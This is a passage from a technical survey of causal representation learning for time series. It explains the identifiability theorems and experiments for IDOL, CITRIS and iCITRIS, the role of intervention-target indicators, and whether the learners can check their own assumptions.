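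In a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ within a single time step, the network links z₁ to z₂ and z₂ to z₃. Replacing z₁ with z₁ + z₂ adds no links, so this step alone does not determine z₁. But if z₁ also depends on its own previous value, and that value does not affect z₂ directly, the replacement does add a link. Because z₁ is the difference between z₁ + z₂ and z₂, its previous value would need links to both. The learner rejects the mixed description because of this extra link. Similarly, a later value that only z₃ influences can separate z₃ from z₂.

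A link between z_i and z_j can prevent recovery of the hidden variables if z_j is also linked to every other neighbour of z_i. If a window of a few steps contains no such pair, IDOL recovers every variable up to order and scale. Lagged arrows point forward in time, so their directions are known. The directions of within-step arrows can also be determined if every pair of variables linked within a step has different causes at the previous step, because these causes create v-structures. Otherwise the learner may obtain only a Markov equivalence class.

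Li, Shen and colleagues tested IDOL on six simulated data sets, with three random seeds per method. Data set D had no within-step effects, and data set E used dense influences to break the sparsity assumption. The table gives the mean correlation coefficients for IDOL and for a method from each of the earlier approaches that assume no arrows (PCL is permutation-contrastive learning).

| Data set | Hidden variables | IDOL | PCL | SlowVAE | iVAE |
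|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| B | 5 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| C | 8 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| D (no within-step effects) | 8 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| E (dense influences) | 8 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| F | 16 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

TDRL, which allows lagged arrows but no within-step ones, did nearly as well as IDOL on A (0.94), less well on C (0.90) and much worse on F (0.59). The three other methods in the table scored low, as expected, because the simulated systems violate their assumptions. Two further competitors normally need recorded interventions or a known grouping of the observations, but were given random ones here, so outperforming them means little. IDOL's drop on E is more informative, because it shows that accuracy falls when influences are dense, as the theory leads us to expect. We can measure this drop only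 because the true variables are known in a simulation, so a user with a real recording could not compute the same score.

The same team used IDOL to forecast recorded human movements. On most of the tasks, its errors were 4% to 34% lower than the best competing method's. But a model can forecast well without having learned the true variables, since the rotated ball can be forecast just as well as the original.

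### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The theorems so far require a single frame to determine the whole hidden state. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement for systems with several layers, such as seasonal, monthly and daily variation in the weather. In these systems, only the lowest layer affects the recording directly, and noise enters at each layer, so the previous frame cannot substitute for the previous hidden state.

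They show that with L layers, 2L + 1 consecutive observations can determine the complete hidden state as a block. For two layers, these are the current observation, the two before it and the two after it. Given the present hidden state, these three groups are independent, so they act like three noisy measurements of it. The observations must also be informative enough that different distributions of the hidden state lead to different distributions of the later observations, and a similar condition must connect the earlier observations to the later ones. The learner then uses the sparse connections between layers to separate the layers, and sufficient variability to separate the variables within each layer.

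Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, consider mechanisms that drift. A car entering a bend does not switch from one set of dynamics to another in an instant. They write the matrix of influences at time t as a weighted average,

W(t) = α_0(t) W_0 + … + α_{K−1}(t) W_{K−1},

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. In training, the learner sees labelled recordings of each pure mechanism W_k. From a new, unlabelled recording it then estimates the weights by least squares. Recovery is guaranteed for up to d + 1 mechanisms with d hidden variables, if the mechanisms differ in linearly independent ways. The error grows when the mechanisms have similar effects on the average state, because many combinations of weights then explain the data almost equally well. In the experiments, the correlation between true and estimated weights reached 0.99.

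The change in shaking that opened this section is close to a theorem about continuous time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, study stochastic differential equations of the form

dz = f(z) dt + G_e dW,

where f gives the systematic motion and G_e dW is random noise whose strength depends on the environment e. They compare two labelled environments with the same f. In each, the noises of the hidden variables are independent, with variances σ²_{e,i}. If the ratios σ²_{2,i}/σ²_{1,i} differ between all the variables, the recordings determine the variables up to order, unit and zero point. No sparsity is necessary, and the arrows in f follow.

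Two environments suffice, where LEAP needs 2n + 1, because a continuous recording contains more information. Over a very short interval Δt, systematic motion is proportional to Δt and noise to √Δt, so the noise dominates. The learner can therefore measure the strength of the noise in every direction at every state. If φ is the function that converts one description into another, with derivative matrix Dφ, then

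Dφ Σ_e Dφᵀ = Σ̃_e for e = 1 and 2,

where Σ_e and Σ̃_e are the diagonal noise covariances in the two descriptions. After rescaling the noise of the first environment to variance 1, Dφ can only be a rotation or reflection. The unequal ratios in the second environment rule out everything except swapping and flipping the axes. Wang and colleagues applied the method to sensor data from the Hardanger Bridge in Norway. Such a bridge keeps the same structure while wind and traffic change how hard it shakes. If wind and traffic strengthened the noise in every hidden variable by the same factor, though, the comparison would reveal nothing.

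### Can a learner check the assumptions?

The main objection to all these theorems is that they make assumptions about the hidden variables, which nobody has recorded. Researchers can check whether the learned variables have independent noise terms, but not whether the true variables do.

In the example of the two adjoining rooms, suppose that the weather warms or cools both together, that draughts carry heat from one to the other, and that these two disturbances are independent with Laplace-distributed noise. Both disturbances reach both rooms, so the noises in the room temperatures are dependent. But the noises in the sum and the difference of the temperatures are independent, and these two quantities satisfy every premise of LEAP's linear theorem. The learner will therefore find the sum and the difference, and its checks will succeed. The recording would contain no sign that a heater in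 one room changes both the sum and the difference.

Even when its premises are true, iVAE's guarantee does not fully apply to any real training run. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what else it requires: unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, a family of approximations that includes the true distribution of the hidden variables given the data, and training that finds the global optimum.

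Yao, Chen and Zhang reply that their assumptions are "generally testable". A recording can refute the assumption of independent noises, but it can't confirm it. The assumption is false if no description with independent noises fits the recording. Some of the other conditions are also testable once we accept the rest. In the theorem about stochastic differential equations, the matrix equation above implies that every description with independent noises has the same set of variance ratios. A learner who has found any such description can therefore check whether the ratios differ without knowing whether its variables are the true ones. Fan and colleagues note that every quantity in their error bounds is measurable. But the learner measures these quantities on the learned variables, so the measurements are informative only if the theorem that recovers those variables already applies.

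Another reply is that the conditions hold for almost all parameter values. Wang and colleagues point out that their condition fails only if two ratios are exactly equal. Yao, Chen and Zhang consider it very unlikely that real noise is perfectly Gaussian. As with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, such arguments assume that the exceptional cases are not especially common in nature. But noise that is the sum of many small independent disturbances tends to be close to Gaussian, and a symmetrical machine may well have equal ratios.

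Parameter values that nearly violate the condition also require much more data. In the dish example, the diagonal noises have a correlation of 0.6 after the change. If the variance of e₁ had risen only from 1 to 1.1, the correlation would be about 0.05. Even for someone who already knew everything but the angle of rotation, it would then take roughly 1,800 steps, instead of about 11, for the correlation to reach twice its standard error. So a condition that holds for almost all parameter values may still hold too weakly to help with a recording of realistic length.

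### Whether changing statistics are interventions

When the variance of e₁ rises from 1 to 4, the mechanism that sets z₁ changes and the mechanism that sets z₂ does not. By the definition in the first section, this is a soft intervention on z₁, whether or not someone caused it deliberately. A new regime in LEAP or a new segment in time-contrastive learning is also a soft intervention, usually on many variables at once. The label shows that the regime is different, but not which mechanisms changed.

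We could also include the strength of the shaking as a variable in the model, with an arrow to z₁. Then nothing outside the model changes a mechanism, and the recording is ordinary observational data about a larger system. Both descriptions are legitimate, but the larger model makes a possible complication easier to see. If someone shakes the dish harder whenever the ball nears the rim, the regime depends on the hidden state, and two regimes differ in more than the strength of the noise.

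Surveys usually call these data observational. Komanduri and colleagues, for instance, discuss LEAP and TDRL under the heading of temporal observational data. But in one experiment, Yao, Chen and Zhang trained TDRL on videos of a cart balancing a pole, under six strengths of gravity and two actions, pushing left and pushing right. They treated each of the twelve combinations as a labelled segment. The experimenter's choice of gravity and the pushes were both interventions in the everyday sense.

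Permutation-contrastive learning, SlowVAE, IDOL and the version of TDRL without regimes use purely observational data, because the mechanisms stay the same throughout. Time-contrastive learning requires the mechanisms to change, but needs no label except the time. LEAP's nonparametric theorem and the two-environment theorem require both a change and a label for it. They use distributions from before and after a change of mechanism, which is level 2 information about the smaller system, even if nobody planned the change. If no such changes occur, longer passive recordings will not compensate, and the learner has to rely on the stationary theorems, which require stricter assumptions about the noise.

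## Knowing which variable was intervened on

LEAP's regime labels do not show which mechanisms changed. Someone who changes a system on purpose often knows which part they changed. For example, a player who presses the button for the left paddle can record at each time step that the button acted only on the left paddle.

### The intervention-target indicator

An intervention-target indicator is a recorded 0 or 1 for each variable and time step. I_i(t) is 1 if someone intervened on variable *i* at step *t*, and 0 if the usual mechanism was at work. *CRL*, a tutorial with code by Nalmpantis and de Goede, prints four rows of these indicators for a sequence of rendered images. The first row contains no interventions, the second contains three at once, the third two and the fourth one. The rows do not give the values that the variables received, so in Pong the learner would know that the program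 had moved the left paddle, but not where to.

In the causal graph, the indicator is an extra cause of its variable:

z_i(t) = f_i(parents of z_i at t−1, I_i(t), noise).

The mechanism f_i is the usual one when the indicator is 0 and the changed one when it is 1. Lippe and colleagues also add an unrecorded variable R(t) that influences all the indicators at step t. In Pong, R(t) represents the program's choice of which variable, if any, to intervene on. The program intervenes on at most one variable at a time, so when the indicator for the ball's height is 1, the indicators for both paddles are 0.

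When the variables are measured, the extra arrows can determine directions that observation alone cannot. In the earlier example of the ball and paddle without time, B → P and P → B both gave a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that in half of the records someone replaces the paddle's height with a random number of variance 4. In those records, the ball's variance stays at 1 if the ball drives the paddle, but rises to 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 = 2.92 if the paddle drives the ball. Only the first graph contains the v-structure B → P ← I_P. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) gives the general rule that interventions leave two graphs indistinguishable exactly when the graphs are still Markov equivalent with the interventions drawn in.

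### When the indicator carries interventional information

We can treat the indicators as variables of a larger system, as we did with the strength of the shaking, so that frames and indicators together form an ordinary joint distribution. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) do this in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*. They pool the data from all experiments, add variables that describe the experiments, and run ordinary causal discovery on the result.

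What set the indicator I determines whether comparing I = 1 with I = 0 gives the effect of an intervention. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of a farmer whose lawn sprinkler runs longer in some seasons than in others. The season also affects the rain, so the days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes do not show how slippery the pavement would be if the farmer chose ten minutes regardless of season.

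Mooij and colleagues distinguish two assumptions that rule out such problems. Exogeneity means that no system variable influences the indicator. A doctor who chooses treatments based on patients' diagnoses violates this assumption. Randomisation means that the indicator and the system have no hidden common cause. Biologists approximate this when they stir a liquid full of cells before dividing it into batches, so that a cell's weight cannot affect which batch it joins. But if a different assistant handles each batch, an analyst may mistake an effect of an assistant's technique for an effect of the chemical added to that batch.

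In a time series, exogeneity can be weakened, because the learner can hold the previous state fixed. The requirement is then

P(z(t) | do(I(t) = 1), z(t−1)) = P(z(t) | I(t) = 1, z(t−1)),

and likewise for I(t) = 0. It holds if, once the previous state is known, nothing that influences the indicator has another route to z(t).

An agent that chooses its actions by looking at the state can meet this requirement. Suppose that a button pushes a ball one unit to the right:

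z(t) = 0.9 z(t−1) + I(t) + noise.

Before each step the ball is equally often at −2 and at 2. From either position, its average next position is exactly 1 higher when the operator presses the button than when the operator doesn't. But the operator presses 90% of the time when the ball is at −2 and 10% of the time when it is at 2. The overall average is therefore −0.44 after a press and 1.44 otherwise, so the button seems to push the ball to the left. A learner with a video can compare steps with and without a press from the same starting position, because the previous frame determines the previous state. It could not do this if the operator always pressed at −2 and never at 2. The comparison still works if the operator's choice also depends on older frames, provided the process is first-order Markov.

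An agent that responds to something unrecorded is a different matter. Suppose that passing lorries shake the table and knock the ball one unit to the left, and that the operator hears each lorry coming and presses the button to compensate:

z(t) = 0.9 z(t−1) + I(t) − L(t) + noise, with I(t) = L(t).

The effects of the button and the lorry cancel, so for any previous position, the ball's next position has the same distribution whether or not someone presses the button. The button therefore appears to have no effect in the recording, and a longer recording would not reveal the mistake. The same requirement fails if someone labels a video afterwards by writing a 1 wherever a variable seems to jump, because the indicator is then an effect of the variable instead of a cause.

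The pooled recording therefore contains level 2 information about the system only if, given the previous state, the indicator is set from outside. We can't tell from the recording whether it was, so someone has to know how the agent chose its actions.

### The rotation with interventions

The ball in the oval dish could be described equally well by its positions z₁ and z₂ along the axes or by its positions w₁ and w₂ along the diagonals. Suppose an experimenter now resets z₁ at randomly chosen steps to a value drawn from a Gaussian with variance 4, while z₂ continues to follow its usual mechanism, whose noise has variance 1.

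Given the past, z₁ and z₂ are still independent at those steps, but the diagonal variables have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and each has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. A description with independent noises therefore cannot use the diagonals. For axes rotated by an angle θ, the covariance has magnitude 1.5 |sin 2θ|, which is 0.51 at 10 degrees and is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees.

The arithmetic is the same as for the harder shaking in the previous section, where a regime label was enough. Knowing the target matters more when the reset is less obvious. Suppose the new value of z₁ has variance 1, like the usual noise. The covariance along the diagonals is then zero with and without the reset, so requiring independence no longer rules them out. But when the ball was previously at z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, w₁ and w₂ both average 0.64 at the next step without a reset and zero with one, so in the diagonal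 description the reset changes two mechanisms at once. A learner that knows each reset had a single target can therefore reject the diagonals.

If the experimenter always resets z₁ and z₂ together, both to variance 4, the recording again cannot distinguish them from the diagonal variables w₁ and w₂. After a reset, w₁ and w₂ have covariance (4 − 4)/2 = 0, each has variance 4, and neither depends on the past, exactly as if someone had reset them together. The two indicators are equal at every step, so they don't rule out the rotation either.

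### The premises of CITRIS

CITRIS turns this reasoning into a general method. It rests on the following premises:

1. The hidden process is first-order Markov, with mechanisms that stay the same except under intervention, only lagged effects, and independent noises.
2. Each frame determines the hidden variables, together with any noise that affects only the picture.
3. The learner receives the frames and the indicators, but not the values that the interventions set.
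4. An intervention changes how its variable is distributed given the previous state. It can be soft.
5. The distribution is faithful to the graph with the indicators included.

A variable may have several dimensions. For example, an object's position can be one variable with three coordinates. CITRIS requires the indicators, but it does not require the earlier methods' conditions on the shape of the noise and on how much the transitions vary.

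Lippe and colleagues first prove, in their Proposition 3.1, that if the interventions in a recording always target two variables together, or never target either, there is a system in which the two cannot be identified from the recording. The proof is the rotation argument given earlier. The proposition rules out a general guarantee, but some systems with joint interventions can still be identified. For example, if the joint resets in the dish drew z₁ and z₂ independently and uniformly from the same interval, the reset positions would fill a square, and only axes parallel to its sides would give independent coordinates.

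### Minimal causal variables

Even an intervention on a single variable may not reveal all of that variable. For example, a ball drifts at random within one of two adjoining boxes, the left spanning 0 to 1 and the right 1 to 2, and it never leaves its box without intervention. An intervention on its horizontal position x moves it to the same place in the other box, for instance from 0.3 to 1.3.

We can write x = b + u, where b is 0 or 1 depending on which box the ball is in, and u is the ball's position within that box. The intervention changes b but not the mechanism of u, so nothing in the recording ties u to b. We could equally well treat u as a separate variable or group it with the ball's height.

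To make this precise, Lippe and colleagues split a variable C into a variable part and an invariable part. A valid split meets three conditions:

- The two parts together determine C, and C determines them.
- Given the parents of C, the invariable part is independent of the indicator.
- Given the parents and the indicator, the two parts are independent of each other.

C can always be split trivially, by putting all of it in the variable part. The minimal causal variable is the variable part of the split that puts as much information as possible into the invariable part. Information is measured with Edwin Jaynes's version of entropy, because the ordinary entropy of a continuous variable changes with its units. With ordinary entropy, the answer would depend on whether the ball was measured in pixels or centimetres.

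In the example, the minimal causal variable of x is the box b. If the intervention instead dropped the ball at a random point in either box, it would also change the distribution of u. The minimal causal variable would then be all of x, even though the ball and its ordinary motion are the same.

The edges of the causal graph can change along with the variables. If a variable has three dimensions with different parents and a soft intervention affects only the first, the minimal causal variable has only the parents of that dimension. Under a perfect intervention, which removes every dependence on the past, the minimal causal variable keeps all the parents of the original variable.

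### What the theorem guarantees

The learner divides its hidden numbers into blocks, one for each of the K variables with an indicator, plus a leftover block 0. It models each transition by a factorised prior:

p(z(t+1) | z(t), I(t+1)) = p(block 0 | z(t)) × Π_i p(block i | z(t), I_i(t+1)),

where *i* runs from 1 to K and the blocks on the right are those at step t+1. Every block may depend on the whole previous state, but block *i* may respond to only one indicator, I_i.

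Theorem 3.3 applies to whichever maximum-likelihood model of this form has the most information in block 0. In that model, block *i* contains exactly the minimal causal variable of C_i, up to an invertible function, provided that C_i still depends on I_i given the previous state and any one other indicator. Block 0 contains everything else. This is the element-wise grade of the first section when the variables have one dimension, but for variables with several, such as a position, the guarantee applies to the block as a whole.

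The proof has three steps. First, a model with each true variable in its own block reaches the highest likelihood, because the true process has the factorised form. Second, no model can reach that likelihood with intervention-dependent information in the wrong block. In the two-box example, suppose an intervention on x occurs at 20% of steps, independently of interventions on the ball's height y. If I_x is known, the next box is certain. If only I_y is known, there is a 20% chance of a swap, or 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and a model that put the box in the block for y would lose that much at every step. Third, the place within the box depends on neither indicator, so it can sit in any block without lowering the likelihood. It ends up in block 0 because that block is required to hold as much information as possible.

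In the talk *Learning Causal Variables from Temporal Sequences with Interventions*, Lippe (2022) restates the proviso as four conditions on the indicators. Someone must intervene on C_i at some steps and leave it alone at others. For every other variable C_j, the indicators of C_i and C_j must differ at some step and agree at another. If an experimenter resets exactly one of two variables at every step, their indicators never agree, because each is 1 minus the other. A model could then put each variable in the other's block and fit the data equally well.

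An intervention can target several variables at once. For example, a recording meets the conditions for C₁, C₂ and C₃ if it includes some passive steps, some interventions on C₁ and C₂ together, and some on C₂ and C₃ together.

In the button example, if the operator's choice is fully determined by the ball's position, the indicator adds no information beyond the previous state and the proviso fails. If the operator compensates for lorries, the ball's position seems not to respond to its own indicator, and a learner that relies on the theorem will put the position in block 0.

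### From the theorem to a network

One version of the method, CITRIS-VAE, is a variational autoencoder that uses the factorised prior. The number of dimensions each variable needs is not known in advance, so the model has more latent dimensions than necessary and learns which block each one belongs to. These assignments are sampled during training from learned probabilities, which are close to 0 or 1 by the end. The theorem requires the information in block 0 to be maximised, and CITRIS-VAE instead reduces the penalty for storing information there by 1%.

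A second network, the target classifier, helps with training. It learns to predict every indicator from the previous state and one block of the current state. The autoencoder learns to make block *i* as informative as possible about I_i, while giving the classifier no more information about the other indicators than I_i itself would give.

CITRIS-NF, the other version, first trains an ordinary autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the images, without trying to separate the variables. It then freezes the autoencoder's parameters and trains a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to convert the autoencoder's code into disentangled blocks. Because the flow is invertible, it loses no information, and the original decoder can still reconstruct the images. The autoencoder can also train on recordings without interventions, which are usually easier to obtain.

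### The Temporal Causal3DIdent experiment

The main test, published in 2022, uses rendered images of an object under a coloured spotlight. Seven variables determine each 64-by-64-pixel image: the object's position (three coordinates), rotation (two angles), shape and colour, the spotlight's direction and colour, and the background's colour. At each step, most of them move partway towards a target value that depends on other variables at the previous step. For example, the object's target height depends on its roll angle, and its target colour matches the surroundings if the object is a hare but contrasts with them if it is a dragon.

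At every step, each variable independently has a 10% chance of an intervention that replaces its value with a uniform random one, so about half of the steps contain at least one intervention. The simpler data set has 150,000 images and shows only a teapot, while the harder one has 250,000 images and seven shapes.

Lippe and colleagues compared CITRIS with SlowVAE, which assumes independent variables and uses no indicators, and with an adapted iVAE, which received the previous frame and all the indicators. After training, they froze each model and fitted small networks to predict the true variables from its blocks. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The variables were independent in the test images, so one could not be predicted from another. Because the baselines have no labelled blocks, they assigned each of the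 baselines' hidden numbers to the variable it matched best, which favours the baselines.

The first figure in each cell of the table is the average R² for a block's own variable. The second is the average of the highest R² for any other variable, which should be zero.

| Data | CITRIS-NF | CITRIS-VAE | iVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.78 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.20 |
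| Seven shapes | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.89 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| Pong | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.17 |

SlowVAE's low scores are expected because the variables strongly influence one another. The comparison with iVAE is more informative because iVAE had the same information as CITRIS-VAE. But the theorem does not explain all of the difference between them. Without the target classifier, CITRIS-VAE scored only 0.79 on the teapot, about the same as iVAE, although the theorem does not involve a classifier. The theorem describes the best possible model, which ordinary training did not find on these images without the classifier's help.

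CITRIS-VAE's remaining errors arise because turning the teapot by 180 degrees swaps the handle and the spout, which changes few pixels. Confusing the two orientations therefore adds little to the reconstruction error, which the network balances against other goals. This problem affects CITRIS-NF less because its autoencoder has already learned to reconstruct the details.

The flow was trained on five shapes and then tested on two new ones, a cow and a head. Its R² was 0.94 on the new shapes, compared with 0.98 on the familiar ones. In a stricter test, the researchers combined the blocks of two images, decoded the result and compared it with the correct picture. The error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance, rose from 0.09 on familiar shapes to 0.23 on new ones, mostly in position and rotation. Some loss is unavoidable, because nothing in the other shapes determines which way a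 cow faces at an angle of zero. The cow and head were new only to the flow. The autoencoder had already been trained on both in recordings without interventions, so the experiment shows that a separation learned on some objects can carry over to others that the autoencoder can already represent.

Further tests matched the theory closely. When the researchers withheld the indicator for the background colour, that colour moved to block 0 and the other variables stayed separate. In a simulation of the two boxes, CITRIS encoded the choice of box in the block for x and the position within the box in block 0, with an average R² of 0.99. Causal discovery on the learned blocks recovered the teapot graph without error. With seven shapes, it added one false arrow, from shape to rotation, the two variables that were hardest to separate. All these simulations were built to satisfy the theory's premises,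 with exact indicators and no hidden common causes.

### What has followed

Lippe and colleagues extended CITRIS to effects within a time step in iCITRIS and to interactions with unlabelled targets in BISCUIT, and other researchers have tried it on a physical system. Later sections cover all three. The rendered images remain in use as a benchmark, for example in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025). *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) tests a method for cell biology on its own temporal version of the underlying images. Like CITRIS, the method separates hidden factors that respond to interventions from those that don't.

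Two studies from autumn 2026 address what CITRIS leaves undetermined, namely the scale of each variable. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, wanted to recover the differential equations of a system from high-dimensional recordings. An unknown curved scale can make a simple equation complicated. Suppose that z decays according to dz/dt = −z, but the learner has stored a number y with z = y + y³. The equation for y is then

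dy/dt = −(y + y³)/(1 + 3y²).

In their simulation of predators and prey, the true equation for the prey has two terms. A standard equation-finding program produced a dozen terms when applied directly to the variables from CITRIS. They therefore added a step that rescales each variable separately to make the equations as short as possible. This recovered both terms, with coefficients of 0.67 and −1.34 (the true values are 0.67 and −1.33). They prove that, for polynomial equations and scales and under some technical conditions, the shortest equations determine each variable's scale except for, at most, a constant factor and a power, or a change of unit and zero point.

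*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang et al., 2026) gets the scale from the interventions themselves. Its learner is given the value each intervention set, such as a domino's lean of 20 degrees, and fits an increasing curve that converts its own readings into those units. This requires more information than CITRIS uses, including labelled images that establish from the start which variables exist. The paper also tests how much interventions help find arrows among variables with no time order. With 1,800 or 3,600 additional intervention records, the learner found the true graph of a simulated domino scene, but with the same number of additional passive images it could not determine the direction of six arrows.

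### Whether the interventions should define the variables

In the talk, Lippe presents minimal causal variables as a way to "define causal variables by the interventions we have". What counts as a variable then depends partly on which interventions are available. For example, a ball's position is one variable if we can only pick the ball up and put it somewhere else, but two if we can slide it along either axis.

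There is a good case for accepting this, because passive data often leave the choice of variables open and something has to settle it. In the example of the two adjoining rooms, the simplest graph used the sum and the difference of the temperatures, which did not help in deciding where to put a heater. If each room has its own heater and the recording includes indicators for both, the learner will find the room temperatures. These are variables that someone can change separately, as planning requires. The approach also avoids unsupported claims, because the learner reports two quantities as one block if no intervention has ever separated them.

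But suppose that the same house has two central controls instead, one that warms both rooms equally and one that pumps heat from one room to the other. Given an indicator for each control, the learner would recover the sum and the difference of the room temperatures as its variables. Two researchers could study the same house, make no mistakes, and publish different variables with different arrows. If someone then opened a window in one room, two mechanisms would change at once in the model learned from the central controls. That model could still describe the event, but much of the reason for wanting a causal model is to represent such an event as a change to a single mechanism.

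Lippe and colleagues have a partial reply. In any description of the process that satisfies the premises, each block contains information about only one variable. In the two boxes, a researcher who treats x as one variable and one who treats b and u as two can both use the learned block for b. The reply does not help with the house, because the indicators for the central controls do not have single targets when the house is described by rooms.

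Applying the theorem involves a circularity. It assumes that each indicator refers to one true variable, but in practice an indicator records which button someone pressed. To treat the button as an intervention on one variable, someone must already have a view of what the variables are. They don't need to name the target of each intervention. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* proves that for interventions on single variables, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to relabelling. But nobody can tell from the record of button presses whether each button acts on a single variable.

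Identifying the variables does not guarantee that the available actions behave as interventions on them, which requires additional assumptions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which the learned variables A and B are identified and two actions look like perfect interventions, one on A and one on B. But the learned model, with an arrow from A to B, is not a valid model of what those actions do.

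These objections matter little to someone who will keep using the same controls, but they matter more when the learned variables have to work for new interventions. For example, if a later experimenter finds a way to nudge the ball within its box, u changes, and CITRIS has stored u in block 0 along with everything else that the earlier interventions did not affect.

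## Effects within a single time step and the interventions needed to find them

CITRIS assumes that every effect takes at least one time step. *iCITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this assumption fails. When someone flips a light switch, the bulb comes on almost at once, so both changes appear in the same frame of a video with a low frame rate.

Many effects appear within a single time step because the data are recorded at longer intervals than the lag between cause and effect. *RnR* (2025) describes this problem in brain imaging, where fMRI scanners measure less often than neural processes change. In finance, according to *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024), reactions follow their causes after a slight lag, but the available figures are aggregated over longer periods. Aggregation can also create false causal links. *The Granularity Paradox*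 (2026) reports a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei that if X drives Y with a lag and Y does not affect X, the aggregated series can show influence in both directions.

One response is to leave within-step arrows out of the model. *seq2cause* (2026), a method for event sequences, does this and relies on the earliest order it can observe. It attributes apparent simultaneity mostly to rounded times, coarse logs or events saved in batches. This is reasonable when the log preserves most of the order, but it does not help with the switch and the bulb, whose order is missing from nearly every frame.

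### An arrow or a mixture

Within-step effects bring back the problem of the ball and paddle without time, where B → P and P → B fitted the data equally well. When the variables are hidden, there is a further difficulty, because a learner can mistake an arrow for mixing and mixing for an arrow. Take two hidden variables that do not affect each other:

z₁(t) = 0.9 z₁(t−1) + e₁(t)
z₂(t) = 0.5 z₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

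Suppose that a learner stores w = z₂ + c z₁ instead of z₂, where c is any number except zero. Substituting z₂ = w − c z₁ into the second equation gives

w(t) = 0.5 w(t−1) + c z₁(t) − 0.5c z₁(t−1) + e₂(t).

In this description, z₁ affects w within the step with weight c. A mixing function that first subtracts c z₁ from w produces exactly the same video, so the recording fits both descriptions equally well. The noises are still e₁ and e₂, which remain independent, so this replacement works for any noise distribution. The rotation of the ball in the oval dish worked only for Gaussian noise of equal strength. CITRIS excludes w only by assuming that there are no within-step arrows.

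Soft interventions may not distinguish the two descriptions. Doubling the noise e₂ or changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 changes only the equation for z₂ in one description and only the equation for w in the other. A soft intervention on z₁ changes only the equation for z₁ in both. The intervention-target indicators therefore fit both descriptions.

A perfect intervention on z₂ does distinguish them. It replaces the second equation with z₂ = V, where V is a random variable independent of z₁. Then w = V + c z₁, which still depends on z₁. If c = 1 and both V and e₁ have variance 1, the correlation between w and z₁, given the previous step, is 0.71. A learner can therefore reject w if it is given that the intervention cut the target off from its causes.

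Lippe and colleagues illustrate this with a blue object under a white spotlight. When the spotlight turns red, the object looks black. Either the spotlight changed the object's colour, which would be an arrow, or it changed only how the object looks, which would be part of the mixing function. If someone fixes the object's colour to green regardless of the spotlight, and the object still looks different under different lights, the light must be affecting its appearance.

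They prove that a learner cannot in general identify a variable that may have within-step causes unless the data include an intervention that removes those causes' effects on it. This applies even if the variable has no within-step causes, as with z₂ above, because the learner does not know that. The intervention may leave the effects of lagged causes in place, for example by setting z₂(t) = 0.5 z₂(t−1) + V. They call an intervention that removes at least the within-step effects "partially perfect".

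This requirement is hard to meet when the recording is slow. If someone knocks a paddle away from the ball for a tenth of a second and the camera takes its next frame half a second later, the paddle may be following the ball again by then. To cut the within-step effect, they would have to keep controlling the paddle until the camera takes that frame.

A learner that wrongly assumes an intervention is perfect can recover the wrong variables without any sign of the error. Suppose that z₁ affects z₂ within a step with weight 1, and that the intervention only replaces the equation for z₂ with z₂ = 0.5 z₁ + V. Under the intervention, z₂ − 0.5 z₁ is independent of z₁, as the true z₂ would be if the intervention were perfect. The learner therefore recovers z₂ − 0.5 z₁ instead of z₂ and gives the arrow a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.

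### Learning the variables and the graph together

With only lagged effects, CITRIS could separate the variables first and look for arrows afterwards, because the variables were independent given the previous step. With within-step effects, the learner needs the graph to know which variables should be independent, and it needs the variables to find the graph. iCITRIS therefore learns both at once. It keeps the blocks of CITRIS but adds within-step parents to the model of each transition:

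p(z(t+1) | z(t), I(t+1)) = p(block 0 | z(t)) × Π_i p(block i | z(t), parents of block i at t+1, I_i(t+1)).

When I_i = 1, the model removes the within-step parents of block *i*.

The theorem behind iCITRIS keeps the premises of CITRIS, except that effects no longer have to be lagged. No indicator may be a deterministic function of another. The theorem also has the following premises:

1. Interventions are at least partially perfect.
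2. The within-step arrows form no loops.
3. Each variable can take the same values with and without an intervention. Otherwise a learner could sometimes work out the indicator from the frame and use a different code for intervened frames.
4. The past or the interventions break every symmetry in a variable's distribution.

To see why the last premise matters, suppose a Gaussian variable z always has mean 3 and interventions change only its variance. The values 1 and 5 are then always equally likely, so a learner could store 6 − z whenever some other variable is positive, and z otherwise, without lowering the likelihood. Nobody could then recover z from the stored number alone. If the mean depends on the past or on the intervention, this switch does lower the likelihood.

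The theorem concerns a model that, among those with the highest likelihood, has the most information in block 0 and the fewest within-step arrows. In this model, block *i* contains the minimal causal variable of C_i, and the graph between the blocks is the true within-step graph of these minimal variables. Conditional independence tests between consecutive steps then give the lagged arrows. An arrow from a part of a variable that no intervention changes may appear as an arrow from block 0.

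The proof begins like the one for CITRIS. It then shows that once the learner has separated the minimal causal variables, the passive and interventional data together determine the graph.

### Training iCITRIS

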